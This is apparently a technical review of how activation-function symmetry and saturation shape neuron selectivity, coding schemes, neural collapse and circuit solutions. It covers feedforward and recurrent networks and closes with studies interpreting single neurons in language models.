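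For ReLU, the penalty is the same for the sparse and shared schemes, so something else must favour the sparse one. A counting argument, which is not in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's paper, suggests that it is favoured because far more weight settings are sparse than shared. A neuron that responds only to the largest class must be silent for the 250 inputs of the other two. With random weights and perpendicular inputs, the probability of this is 2^(−250). If three neurons carry the classes, only those three must meet such a strict condition, and the weights of the others can vary much more freely.

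This advantage exists only if noise lets the network explore different settings. Without noise, the sigmoidal networks still reached the redundant scheme, although a few neurons had a different code in some runs. The ReLU networks also developed codes, but in every run these involved more neurons than in the sparse scheme. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky suspect that the networks got stuck in local minima. The equal penalties may be another reason, since weight decay alone does not favour merging several identical neurons into one.

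*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) reports a similar concentration in a ReLU network trained with noise on a different task. The target was the parity of four out of 35 binary inputs (whether an even or odd number of the four were switched on). Only nine of the 512 hidden neurons came to correlate strongly with the target. A simplified theory in which neurons don't interact individually predicted much weaker specialisation.

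### Permutation symmetry breaking

Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, does not change a network's output. Theiss and colleagues include this permutation symmetry and ReLU's scaling property among the reasons that weights can change without changing the network's function. Every solution therefore has many equally good copies in which the same codes belong to different neurons.

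A linear network moves between these copies during sampling, and each neuron's readout weights take on the full range of possible values. In the last hidden layer of a sigmoidal or ReLU network, each neuron keeps its code. Two neurons could exchange codes only by passing through very improbable weight settings, so the network stays near one copy. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call this permutation symmetry breaking. The task and the activation function determine which codes occur, but the assignment of codes to neurons is random.

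In networks with two hidden layers, ReLU neurons keep their codes in both layers. Sigmoidal neurons in the first layer continue to swap codes, but the overall coding scheme stays the same. Once the neurons are reordered, the last sampled network looks like the first.

### Digits and photographs

The same schemes appeared when van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained networks with 100 neurons per layer on 100 MNIST images of the digits 0, 1 and 2. All linear neurons responded to the digits to varying degrees, the sigmoidal neurons formed groups, and three ReLU neurons each responded to one digit. The codes largely carried over to new images.

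These networks had lower test errors than networks with random hidden features, mainly because their predictions varied less between sampled networks. In the linear case, the average prediction was exactly the same as with random features. A network can therefore have clear codes in its hidden layer and be only modestly more accurate than one with random features.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky tested only sigmoidal networks on CIFAR-10. A network trained on 100 greyscale images from three classes had neurons with clear codes for the training images but not for new ones, and its predictions on new images were close to guessing. A larger network with two layers of 1,000 neurons, using all 50,000 training images, reached 45% accuracy on the ten classes, and its codes generalised to new images to varying degrees. There is no corresponding evidence on photographs for the sparse ReLU scheme.

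### Different codes with the same similarities

Measures based on the similarity between responses, such as kernel alignment, cannot distinguish a sparse scheme from a redundant one. Suppose a layer of 500 neurons represents two classes. In the sparse scheme, a single, different neuron responds to each class with a strength of √500. In the redundant scheme, a different half of the neurons responds to each class, each neuron with a strength of √2. In both schemes, the product of a neuron's responses to two inputs, averaged over the layer, is 1 if the inputs belong to the same class and 0 if they don't.

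The two versions differ only by a rotation of the space of responses. Most rotations would produce negative responses, which ReLU and sigmoidal neurons cannot give. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) applies this to biological neurons, whose firing rates cannot be negative, and notes that ReLU networks develop more modular responses. But the restriction to non-negative responses does not favour either version here, because both already satisfy it.

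### Specialisation for whole classes

Each of the three strongly responding ReLU neurons is specialised for one class and responds about equally to all inputs of that class. Alleman and colleagues' selective neurons instead respond most strongly to one cluster within a class. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky's perpendicular inputs have random labels and no clusters, so there are no subgroups within a class for a neuron to specialise in. In the four-cluster task, the counterpart of one of these three neurons would be a neuron with weights x1 + x2.

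Long regularised training would probably favour class neurons even if the classes did contain clusters, because class neurons incur a smaller weight penalty. In the four-cluster task with a single output of +1 or −1 and no biases, the products of incoming and readout weight lengths add up to 2√2, or about 2.8, for two class neurons and to 4 for four cluster detectors. With k clusters per class, the total for class neurons is smaller by a factor of √k.

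Weight decay alone might not cause the change. If the clusters are perpendicular and a ReLU neuron has a negative preactivation at x2, weight decay shrinks that preactivation towards zero but never makes it positive. Noise can push it over the threshold, and the neuron then starts learning from x2. The ReLU neurons in Alleman and colleagues' experiments may therefore be selective partly because they were trained without a weight penalty. This is a prediction based on the penalty, and neither study shows it.

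### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a related pattern, which they called neural collapse. It appears in the last hidden layer of many classifiers when training continues after they classify every training example correctly. The layer's responses to inputs of the same class converge towards a single point, and its average responses to the different classes become equally far apart.

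A common measure of the first property is:

NC1 = (variance within classes) / (variance between classes)

Both variances are summed over all neurons, and NC1 approaches zero as the classes collapse. In the noise-free example layers from the four-cluster task, NC1 is 0 with one neuron per class, 2 with one neuron per cluster, and about 0.67 with the predicted mixture of ReLU neurons.

The average responses in van Meegen and Sompolinsky's sigmoidal and ReLU networks have the geometry of neural collapse, but random variation around the averages remains. The coding schemes are more specific than collapse, because rotating the responses can destroy the codes without changing the geometry.

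### What survives the collapse

A common theoretical model of collapse lets the last layer's responses take any values, so the optimum depends only on the labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether the structure of the inputs disappears in a trained network. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels. This resembles Alleman and colleagues' test with photographs.

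The responses collapsed into five groups, as expected. But within each group, images of the same original class remained closer to each other than to images of the other class. These differences were small compared with the distances between groups, and persisted after 1,000 epochs of training.

To measure how much information remained, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu split each of the five groups in two with a clustering algorithm that had no access to the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the last layer's responses to predict the resulting ten clusters. With the best matching of clusters to original classes, the classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on new images, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. NC1 can therefore be very small while the differences within a class remain easy to recover. The Tanh layers in Alleman and colleagues' four-cluster task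 also combined small differences with high decoding accuracy.

More structure survives when the merged classes look less alike. When the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were merged into their 20 official groups, the network's responses to bicycles and motorcycles overlapped but were separate from its responses to buses, pickup trucks and trains. Its responses to crabs and lobsters also overlapped. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu grouped the classes at random instead, the network kept them apart much better.

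In the reverse experiment, they randomly assigned the images in each CIFAR-10 class to one of two labels. The responses first formed ten groups that followed the content of the images, and later separated into 20 that followed the labels, with traces of the original ten still visible.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found that structure within classes survived in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, although all three normally use ReLU. Learning rate and weight decay also affected its strength. A one-sided activation function is therefore not enough to preserve differences within a class in deep networks.

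Their theorem covers almost the same four-cluster task as Alleman and colleagues' analysis, with fixed readout weights and perpendicular centres. They prove that the hidden layer separates x1 from x2 even though both have the same label. Their activation function is odd, unlike ReLU. It equals z³/3 between −1 and 1 and continues in straight lines on both sides, so it never saturates.

Near zero, this function strengthens a within-class preference in the same way as z²·Tanh(z). In the worked example, a neuron that starts at 0.1 for x1 and 0.05 for x2 reaches 0.5 for x1 and about 0.08 for x2 at time 8.

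The theorem describes an early stage of training, when the errors are still nearly constant, so it doesn't explain why the structure survives collapse. It also requires very many dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, one combination that meets its conditions is about 14 neurons and 83 training examples in a million dimensions.

### How the activation function affects collapse

In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) compared five activation functions in networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST with weight decay. Training began with 200 epochs on the usual classification loss and then switched to squared error, which made the classes collapse faster.

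| Activation function | Lowest NC1 threshold reached | Average epoch |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.01 | 297 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.01 | 280 |
| Tanh | 0.05 | 220 |
| GELU | 0.05 | 260 |
| SiLU | levelled off just above 0.05 | – |

ReLU networks ended with less variation within classes than Tanh networks. This result is not directly comparable with Alleman and colleagues', though it looks like the opposite. Each digit has its own label in Rupa's experiments, so NC1 measures all the variation among images of one digit, not a preference between clusters that share a label. Rupa's networks also had more layers than the basic four-cluster network, and used weight decay and a different loss.

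Saturation does not explain the order. Leaky ReLU saturates on neither side and collapsed as deeply as ReLU, while GELU and SiLU flatten only on the left and collapsed less. ReLU and leaky ReLU share the scaling property, so Rupa examined whether it explains another difference, the average length of the last layer's response vectors at collapse. The length was about 1 for both and between 1.3 and 3.3 for the other functions. This grouping disappeared when Rupa measured the networks at the same NC1 of 0.05, where the lengths were 1.8 for ReLU, 1.7 for leaky ReLU, 2.1 for GELU and 1.3 for Tanh. SiLU did not reliably reach that level. Each function had only three to five runs, so smaller differences are uncertain.

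*Flat oceans* (2026) adds a linear baseline. In MNIST networks with 128 neurons per layer, responses became concentrated within classes with ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU, but not to a comparable degree with linear neurons. Nonlinearity therefore contributed to this collapse in these networks, whether or not the activation function saturated.

The training procedure had at least as clear an effect as the activation function. In Rupa's ReLU networks, NC1 stayed above 0.076 during 600 epochs on the classification loss alone, although the networks classified every training image correctly from epoch 10. After the switch to squared error, the networks collapsed with weight decay between 0.00001 and 0.0001, but at 0.0005 NC1 stalled at about 0.03, so more weight decay does not always reduce variation within a class.

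## Tasks with changing context and networks with memory

In every task so far, each input always had the same correct answer. In many other tasks, the answer also depends on a context signal or on earlier inputs. ReLU networks trained on a contextual task developed no neurons specialised in a single context, although a ReLU neuron could respond in one context and stay silent in the rest. In recurrent networks, which carry information over from earlier inputs, the sigmoid can behave more like ReLU than like Tanh, even though it saturates on both sides.

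### Linear pathways with switches

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, analyse ReLU networks by matching them to gated linear networks. A gated linear network consists of several linear networks, or pathways, and a set of gates that switch each pathway on or off for each input. With one hidden layer, its output is:

output(x) = g1(x) B1 A1 x + g2(x) B2 A2 x + …

The matrix A_p contains the weights into the hidden neurons of pathway p, B_p contains the weights out of them, and the gate g_p(x) is 1 or 0. The network can compute nonlinear functions only because its gates depend on the input.

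A ReLU neuron fits this description, since max(0, z) equals z times a gate that is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. This gate is also ReLU's slope. Jarvis and colleagues look for a few gating patterns, each shared by many neurons, that reproduce the ReLU network's output throughout training. They share gates because giving every neuron its own would match any ReLU network but explain little.

Each pathway therefore learns only from the inputs that open its gate. With squared error, the weights into pathway p change as follows, where τ sets the time scale and the sum covers all pathways j:

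τ dA_p/dt = B_pᵀ [C_p − Σ B_j A_j D_jp]

C_p is the average of g_p·y·xᵀ over the training examples and measures how inputs and targets are related on examples where gate p is open. D_jp is the average of g_j·g_p·x·xᵀ and measures how much pathways j and p share their inputs. The bracket contains the part of the input-target relation that the pathways combined have not yet learned.

For a single pathway learning one relation, with strength b in both layers, this reduces to:

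τ db/dt = b(s − b²d)

Here s and d are the strengths of the relation in C_p and D_pp. When weights start small, learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s, as in an ordinary linear network, so the pathway with the largest s learns first. The reduction assumes that C_p and D_jp can be split into the same input directions and that the weights line up with those directions, as Atanasov and colleagues found in linear networks.

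### When class neurons outrun single-input neurons

Jarvis and colleagues first tested the method on four inputs in two classes. The inputs' first two coordinates form an XOR pattern, and the third is Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. Of the two gated networks, one has a pathway for each class and the other has a pathway for each input.

If the first two coordinates are ±1, the strength s is Δ/2 for a class pathway and √(2 + Δ²)/4 for a single-input pathway. These are equal at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, the crossover point that Jarvis and colleagues derive. ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons and very small initial weights followed the loss curve of whichever gated network learned faster. Below the crossover they learned a nonlinear boundary, although a linear one can separate the classes whenever Δ is above zero.

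A class pathway is faster if the sum of its two inputs is longer than either input alone. For inputs of equal length, this means that they are less than 120° apart. Perpendicular clusters meet this condition, which agrees with the earlier calculation that neurons averaging over a class grow fastest. If the clusters of a class are more than 120° apart, single-cluster detectors grow faster. ReLU networks that start from very small weights can therefore develop either kind of neuron, depending on the inputs.

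### Three contexts but no context-specific neurons

In the main task, each input specifies one item and one of three contexts, and every item appears in every context. The network must output the item's properties, some of which apply in all contexts and others in only one. A linear network can't learn this task because it can only add the effect of the item to the effect of the context.

The trained ReLU networks matched a gated network with four pathways, although a separate group of neurons for each context would also solve the task. A common pathway is open for every input and learns what a linear network can. The other three are each open in two of the three contexts and correct the remaining errors.

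The following simplified example shows how such pathways can produce a property that an item should have only in context 1:

| Pathway | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Open in 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Open in 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Open in 2 and 3 | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Total output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No pathway gives the right answer on its own. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity, meaning that each neuron responds in several contexts, but the neurons fall into a few groups with clearly different roles.

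The loss curves of the ReLU network, the simulated gated network and the equations agreed closely. Sampled outputs matched at several points during training, and the two hidden layers arranged the inputs in nearly the same way. A gated network with one pathway per context had a different loss curve and learned more slowly.

### Why shared neurons learn faster

Jarvis and colleagues attribute the result to learning speed. They show that removing an input feature or an output from a pathway cannot increase the strength of its strongest relation. Removing examples from the common pathway cannot increase it either, because that pathway's outputs are all positive. The fastest possible pathway is therefore open for every example and connected to every feature and output.

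The next step limits which gates a ReLU neuron can implement. In this task, its preactivation is one number for the item plus another for the context. Suppose it is positive for item 1 in context 1 and for item 2 in context 2. Swapping the contexts leaves the sum of the two preactivations unchanged, so the new preactivations can't both be negative. Jarvis and colleagues conclude from this that a useful gate must depend on the context alone or open for a single example. Their proof sketch omits the possible case where a ReLU neuron is active for three of the four combinations of item and context. The close match with trained networks is therefore stronger evidence than this part of the proof.

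Two designs remain for the context pathways, with each pathway open in either one context or two. Jarvis and colleagues simulated both and found that the two-context design learned faster.

A calculation that is not in their paper suggests that, if both designs include a common pathway, the two-context design gains its advantage before that pathway has learned the best linear fit. Once the pathway has learned this fit, the remaining errors for each item add up to zero over the three contexts. The errors in contexts 1 and 2 together are then the negative of the error in context 3, so a pathway open in the first two contexts gets as strong a learning signal as one open only in the third. Before that point, the pathways in the two-context design receive twice as many examples of the properties that all contexts share.

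Context pathways were shared across more contexts as the number of contexts increased. In tasks with three, four and five contexts, each context pathway was open in all contexts but one. Adding a second hidden layer did not produce context-specific neurons either. The first layer stayed active for every input and acted as a linear layer, while the second again used a common pathway and pathways open in two of three contexts. The gated networks matched the ReLU networks less closely here, because both varied between runs and did not always learn the best features.

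ReLU neurons can act as gates because they saturate on one side, but the task and the race between pathways determine which gates remain. In Alleman and colleagues' two-output experiment, where the readout weights were fixed, ReLU neurons instead came to respond most to single clusters. Jarvis and colleagues did not compare ReLU with Tanh, so their results do not show whether a symmetric function would lead to more or less sharing.

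### The same tasks with ReLU, sigmoid and Tanh

Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, make such a comparison in recurrent networks. The units of a recurrent network (the usual name for its neurons) receive each other's responses as well as the outside input u, so their responses y change over time:

τ dy/dt = −y + f(W_rec y + W_in u)

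In the main task, the network receives a motion signal and a colour signal, each favouring left or right, and a cue that determines which signal counts. In a second task, it must respond only if an input exceeds 0.5. In a third, it must remember a briefly shown number and report it later. For each activation function, Tolmachev and Engel trained 100 networks of 100 units in which every unit could both excite and inhibit others, and another 100 in which each unit could only excite or only inhibit. They analysed the best 50 of each kind.

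On the main task, the sigmoid networks resembled the ReLU networks:

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturates | on the left | on both sides | on both sides |
| Possible responses | 0 and above | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Activity while only the cue is on | stays near zero | stays near zero | separates by context at once |
| Selectivity of units, plotted in two dimensions | a cross with long arms | a cross with long arms | a central cluster and a few outliers |
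| Stable states | compact groups for each context and choice | compact groups for each context and choice | broad sheets, one for each context |
| Effect of very strong irrelevant signals | they bias the choice | they bias the choice | none |

The stable states are fixed points, in which the network stays as long as its input is constant. In Tanh networks, these fixed points retain more information about the irrelevant signal.

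Part of the difference in selectivity comes from the shape of the activation function rather than from learning. Networks with different activation functions differed in activity and selectivity even when their connections were random or shuffled, and training increased the difference. The fixed points of these random and shuffled networks were largely indistinguishable, so the differences between the trained networks' fixed points reflect learning.

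### Two ways to ignore a signal

To find out how the networks solved the main task, Tolmachev and Engel fitted an eight-node circuit to each of the ten best networks of each kind. These circuits reproduced 95–97% of the variance in the networks' target behaviour and 71–92% of the variance in their internal activity.

In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context cue inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant signal. If inhibition lowers a ReLU node's preactivation by 2, an irrelevant signal of 1 has no effect, but a signal of 3 produces a response of 1. In the Tanh circuits, the cue pushes the irrelevant nodes far into the upper flat part of the curve and the relevant nodes into the lower one. An irrelevant node's response is then already close to its maximum of 1, so even a strong positive signal barely changes it. A relevant signal moves its node out of the lower flat part and changes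 the output.

The circuits therefore predict that the networks will react differently to irrelevant signals stronger than any in training, and simulations of the full networks confirmed this. The Tanh solution is more robust, but strong irrelevant stimuli also distract people, so Tolmachev and Engel consider the ReLU and sigmoid networks closer to human behaviour.

### Why the sigmoid sides with ReLU

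In the main task, the sigmoid networks resembled the ReLU networks, whose responses also cannot be negative, more than the Tanh networks. This suggests that two-sided saturation did not decide the outcome, since sigmoid and Tanh both have it. The grouping was weaker in the other two tasks. Tolmachev and Engel found that the ReLU and sigmoid networks were still closer to each other overall than to the Tanh networks, but that sigmoid solutions often differed as much from ReLU solutions as from Tanh solutions.

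The sigmoid's range alone cannot explain the result. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled Tanh, so any recurrent Tanh network can be rewritten as a sigmoid network with the same output if its weights and biases can take any value. Tolmachev and Engel, however, kept all input and output weights at zero or above. In the Tanh solution, the negative responses of the relevant nodes cancel the positive responses of the irrelevant ones at the output. Sigmoid responses are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way without negative output weights.

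Training also penalised strong responses, which may have contributed. A Tanh unit's curve is steepest where its response is zero, whereas a sigmoid unit with a response near zero is on the flat lower part of its curve. With the steep sigmoid used here, a preactivation of −0.5 gives a response of only 0.02 and a slope less than a tenth of the maximum, so the unit behaves much like a ReLU unit below its threshold. Repeating the comparison with free output weights, and then without the penalty, would separate these two explanations.

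### Task clusters and single units

Non-negative responses can also force units to divide up a task. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) studies networks that keep a running total of their inputs. A linear unit can represent both positive and negative totals because its response can change sign. In the ReLU networks, some units responded to positive totals and others to negative ones, although their preactivations remained proportional to the total.

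Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, found a similar division in networks trained on 15 tasks. They measured how much each unit's response varied during each stage of each task. With non-negative activation functions, many units varied strongly in some stages and hardly at all in others. With Tanh, units tended to vary across a broader range of stages.

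The Tanh networks still kept different computations apart without assigning them to different units. This is possible because Tanh units can have negative responses. If two computations must produce perpendicular patterns of activity to avoid interfering with each other, two Tanh units can produce (1, 1) and (1, −1), with both units active in each pattern. When responses can't be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1).

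An earlier experiment that Driscoll and colleagues built on complicates this explanation. It covered 256 recurrent networks and 20 tasks, and included a rectified Tanh, which is zero for negative preactivations and equals Tanh for positive ones. Most networks with ReLU or the similar but smooth softplus developed more than five clusters of units that were active in the same tasks. About 80% of the networks with Tanh or rectified Tanh had only two clusters, the minimum the method allowed. Rectified Tanh is never negative, so this result points to saturation at large positive preactivations, much as the clipped ReLU results did in Alleman and colleagues' experiments.

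However, the evidence is limited because no standard recurrent network with Tanh or rectified Tanh learned all 20 tasks. The networks that did used a more complex design, with additional units that control how quickly the memory changes. Driscoll and colleagues also used a measure other than the number of clusters, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Saturation and non-negative responses may both affect how units specialise, and their relative importance may depend on the task and the training constraints.

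### Where the activation function makes little difference

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion by looking at how a network's fixed points are connected. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, using four designs with either ReLU or Tanh. With both functions, networks trained to remember three binary values typically had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination, with similar routes between them. In networks trained to produce sine waves, the fixed points again showed no systematic difference in structure.

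The structure of the fixed points differed between ReLU and Tanh networks in only one of the three tasks, in which the context determined which of two signals the network had to add up. The activation function affected the geometry of the networks' activity in all three tasks. In the context task, trained ReLU networks were on average more similar to untrained ReLU networks than to trained Tanh networks.

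The activation function can also change the type of solution a recurrent network learns. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that some Tanh networks settled into repeating cycles of activity, but ReLU networks trained the same way never did.

Even when two networks have the same structure of fixed points, their units can have different roles. A single Tanh unit that excites itself with a weight of 2 has stable responses at about 0.96 and −0.96, so it can store a binary value on its own. A single ReLU unit cannot do this, because above a critical weight its response can grow without limit, and below that weight it has only one stable response. Tolmachev and Engel therefore note that three Tanh units are enough to store three binary values, whereas a ReLU network needs a larger circuit for each value.

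## Activation symmetry and single neurons in larger networks

Large language models mostly use GELU or SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU with the same kind of symmetry, and often combine them with a gate. Several studies from 2026 measure the effects of this symmetry in larger networks or describe what single neurons in language models do. None compares matched networks to test whether the symmetry makes neurons selective within a class.

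### GELU, SiLU and gated units

GELU, the Gaussian error linear unit, is z·Φ(z), where Φ is the normal probability function from the noise calculations. SiLU, the sigmoid linear unit, is z times the sigmoid. Φ and the sigmoid each equal one half plus an odd function, and z times an odd function is even, so GELU and SiLU both equal z/2 plus an even function, as ReLU does. Tanh, which equals (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), has no even part because changing the sign of z changes the sign of the numerator and leaves the denominator the same.

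| | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even part at z = 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Slope at z = 1 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Slope at z = −1 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Lowest point | all z ≤ 0 | z ≈ −0.75 | z ≈ −1.28 | none |

GELU and SiLU dip slightly below zero and then flatten out as the input becomes more negative, so their slope is negative to the left of the lowest point. This changes the worked example with perpendicular clusters. If a neuron's preactivations start at 0.5 for x1 and −0.5 for x2, both rise, and the difference between them grows from 1 to about 2.2 with SiLU, or 2.6 with GELU, and then levels off. But if the preactivation for x2 starts at −1.5, which is beyond the lowest point, it falls further and the neuron never learns to respond to x2. Without noise, these neurons therefore recover a cluster if its preactivation starts slightly below zero,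 but not if it starts far below.

A gated neuron has two weight vectors, g and u, and its response is a product:

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

This version is called SwiGLU. When g·x is far below zero, the gate is closed, so the response is close to zero and the input hardly changes either weight vector. When the gate is open, the response can be positive or negative, depending on u·x.

The product can also strengthen a preference between two clusters that both open the gate. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the gate uses ReLU and both weighted sums start at 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2. With equal errors, each sum grows at a rate equal to the other sum's current value, so by time 3 both are about 20 at x1 and 10 at x2. An ordinary ReLU neuron with these starting values would reach 4 and 3.5. In a real network, the errors at x1 would shrink sooner and limit this growth. Still, a gated neuron can come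 to prefer part of a class for a reason unrelated to saturation.

### The signs and sizes of responses

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Sign Code*, split each neuron's response into its sign and its magnitude. They count a silent ReLU neuron as negative. If μ₊ is the average magnitude of a neuron's positive responses and μ₋ that of all its other responses, the magnitude asymmetry ratio is:

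δ = (μ₊ − μ₋)/(μ₊ + μ₋)

A neuron with average magnitudes of 0.9 and 0.1 has a ratio of 0.8. The ratio is exactly 1 for any ReLU neuron that is ever active, because μ₋ is zero. A Tanh neuron has a ratio of 0 if its preactivations are spread symmetrically around zero.

Göring and colleagues trained 240 networks with SiLU and another 240 with Tanh on CIFAR-10, varying the number of layers and neurons. These are some of the ratios, averaged over a layer:

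| Neurons per layer | Hidden layers | SiLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| 256 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.001 |
| 1,024 | 12 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 0.66 | 0.000 |

They attribute the lower ratios in large SiLU networks to preactivations that lie closer to zero, where SiLU is nearly straight.

The averages for Tanh do not show that single Tanh neurons are balanced. Reversing the signs of all of a Tanh neuron's weights leaves the network's output unchanged but turns δ into −δ. Random starting weights make both versions equally likely, so the average δ over a large layer would be close to zero even if every neuron had a large ratio. Averaging the absolute values of δ would show whether single neurons are balanced.

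Even a neuron's own ratio does not show whether the neuron is selective within a class, because the ratio does not depend on which inputs produce the responses. A ReLU neuron that detects only x1 and one that responds equally to x1 and x2 both have a ratio of 1.

The symmetry of the activation function affects how much a network depends on response magnitudes. In networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Göring and colleagues replaced every magnitude with a random number and restored the original signs at each layer. Accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points with ReLU, 34 with GELU, 32 with SiLU and only 2 with Tanh. The drops follow the same order as the size of each function's even part, which has the same value at z and −z and so cannot be recovered from the sign. When they instead reversed 20% of the signs, accuracy fell to near chance with all four functions.

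In another of their experiments, more relevant to how neurons respond within a class, they added a penalty that discouraged images of the same digit from activating the same neurons. A SiLU network with eight hidden layers still reached 97% accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images fell to about 40%, compared with about 80% for similar networks without the penalty. ReLU and GELU networks also deteriorated sharply, and Tanh networks less so. Sharing neurons among images of a class therefore seems to help these networks generalise. But the digits had no labelled subgroups, and the penalty acted on the whole pattern of active neurons, so the result does not show how many neurons responded to only part of a class.

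The comparisons between Tanh and the other functions also varied more than the activation function. The Tanh networks had a different distribution of initial weights, a learning rate one fifth as large, and a different form of the penalty on shared neurons. A test of the mechanism would have to control for the size of the initial weights, since it can determine whether a ReLU neuron averages over its class.

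### Exchanging neurons without changing the output

The symmetry of the activation function also determines which neurons can replace each other. Theiss and colleagues catalogue such exchanges for networks with one hidden layer:

| Change to the weights | ReLU | GELU and SiLU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neurons together with all their weights | yes | yes | yes |
| Split a neuron into copies that share its readout weight | yes | yes | yes |
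| Multiply the incoming weights by a positive number and divide the readout weight by it | yes | no | no |
| Reverse the signs of the incoming weights and the readout weight | no | no | yes |
| Reverse only the incoming weights, while other neurons supply the missing linear function | yes | yes | no |

The last exchange works because f(z) − f(−z) = z, which holds for ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The same identity explains why anti-aligned ReLU students can sometimes copy their teacher. If several neurons reverse direction together, these linear differences can cancel, so no extra neurons are needed.

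In the four-cluster task, reversing the weights of ReLU neurons can change their selectivity without changing the network's output. Suppose three neurons have weights x1, x2 and −(x1 + x2), each with a readout weight of 1. The first two are cluster detectors, since one responds only to the centre x1 and the other only to x2. The third responds to neither. If all three weight vectors are reversed, the first two neurons become silent at both centres, while the third now has weights x1 + x2 and responds equally to both, averaging over the class. The output stays the same for every input because the three original weight vectors add up to zero.

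Weight decay penalizes these versions equally because their weights have the same sizes. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights leaves only one possible pattern of similarity between inputs. One condition is that the neurons' contributions to the linear part are independent. Here those contributions cancel, so the condition is not met.

Tanh allows less freedom. According to Theiss and colleagues, every neuron in the smallest version of a Tanh network reappears, possibly with its sign flipped, in all the equivalent networks that these exchanges can produce. Larger versions can also contain extra neurons whose contributions cancel. The catalogue of exchanges may not include every way to preserve a network's output, so the result may not hold for every network with the same output.

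A Tanh neuron's preference for one cluster is therefore harder to remove by redistributing the layer's computation among its neurons, but the sign of its response means nothing by itself. With ReLU, GELU and SiLU, even the set of inputs that activates a neuron can depend on how that computation is divided. Showing that a neuron responds to x1 does not show that the network's function requires an x1 detector.

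Gated neurons combine features of both cases. Reversing the signs of u and the neuron's output weights leaves the output unchanged, as with Tanh. Reversing the sign of the gate's weights g leaves a difference of (g·x)(u·x), which other neurons would have to supply to keep the output unchanged. The sign of a SwiGLU neuron's response is therefore arbitrary, but the side on which its gate opens is much less arbitrary.

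### One main job per neuron in language models

Each neuron in a language model's feedforward layers multiplies a fixed output vector by its response and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that later layers read. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning that the context determines how strongly, and with which sign, the neuron adds its fixed vector.

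Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats a neuron's positive and negative responses as separate poles, so a neuron with one job at each pole can have two jobs in total. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

These percentages depend on how weak a response still counts and how broadly one defines a job. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Some of its responses that seemed unrelated predicted that the next word was "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata presents the percentages as a rough guide and considers it more important to find out why different things share a neuron. According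 to the essay, a neuron often grows by adding related cases. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's role by the circuits it belongs to, meaning the earlier neurons that activate it and the later components that use its output. They group similar circuits into modes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more influence than the others, although some had several unrelated roles.

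They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong responses from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" could pass this test even if the neuron responded only to the Titanic, so the 95% accuracy is little evidence of how narrowly a neuron responds.

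Shone and Dunlap judge neurons mainly by what they add to the output. They interpret the output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and test these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Their figure of about 1% for unrelated concepts therefore concerns single contributions to the output, and does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input.

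One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated, so the neuron has a single job only when judged by its output. It does this job through negative responses, because only these occur while its gate is open.

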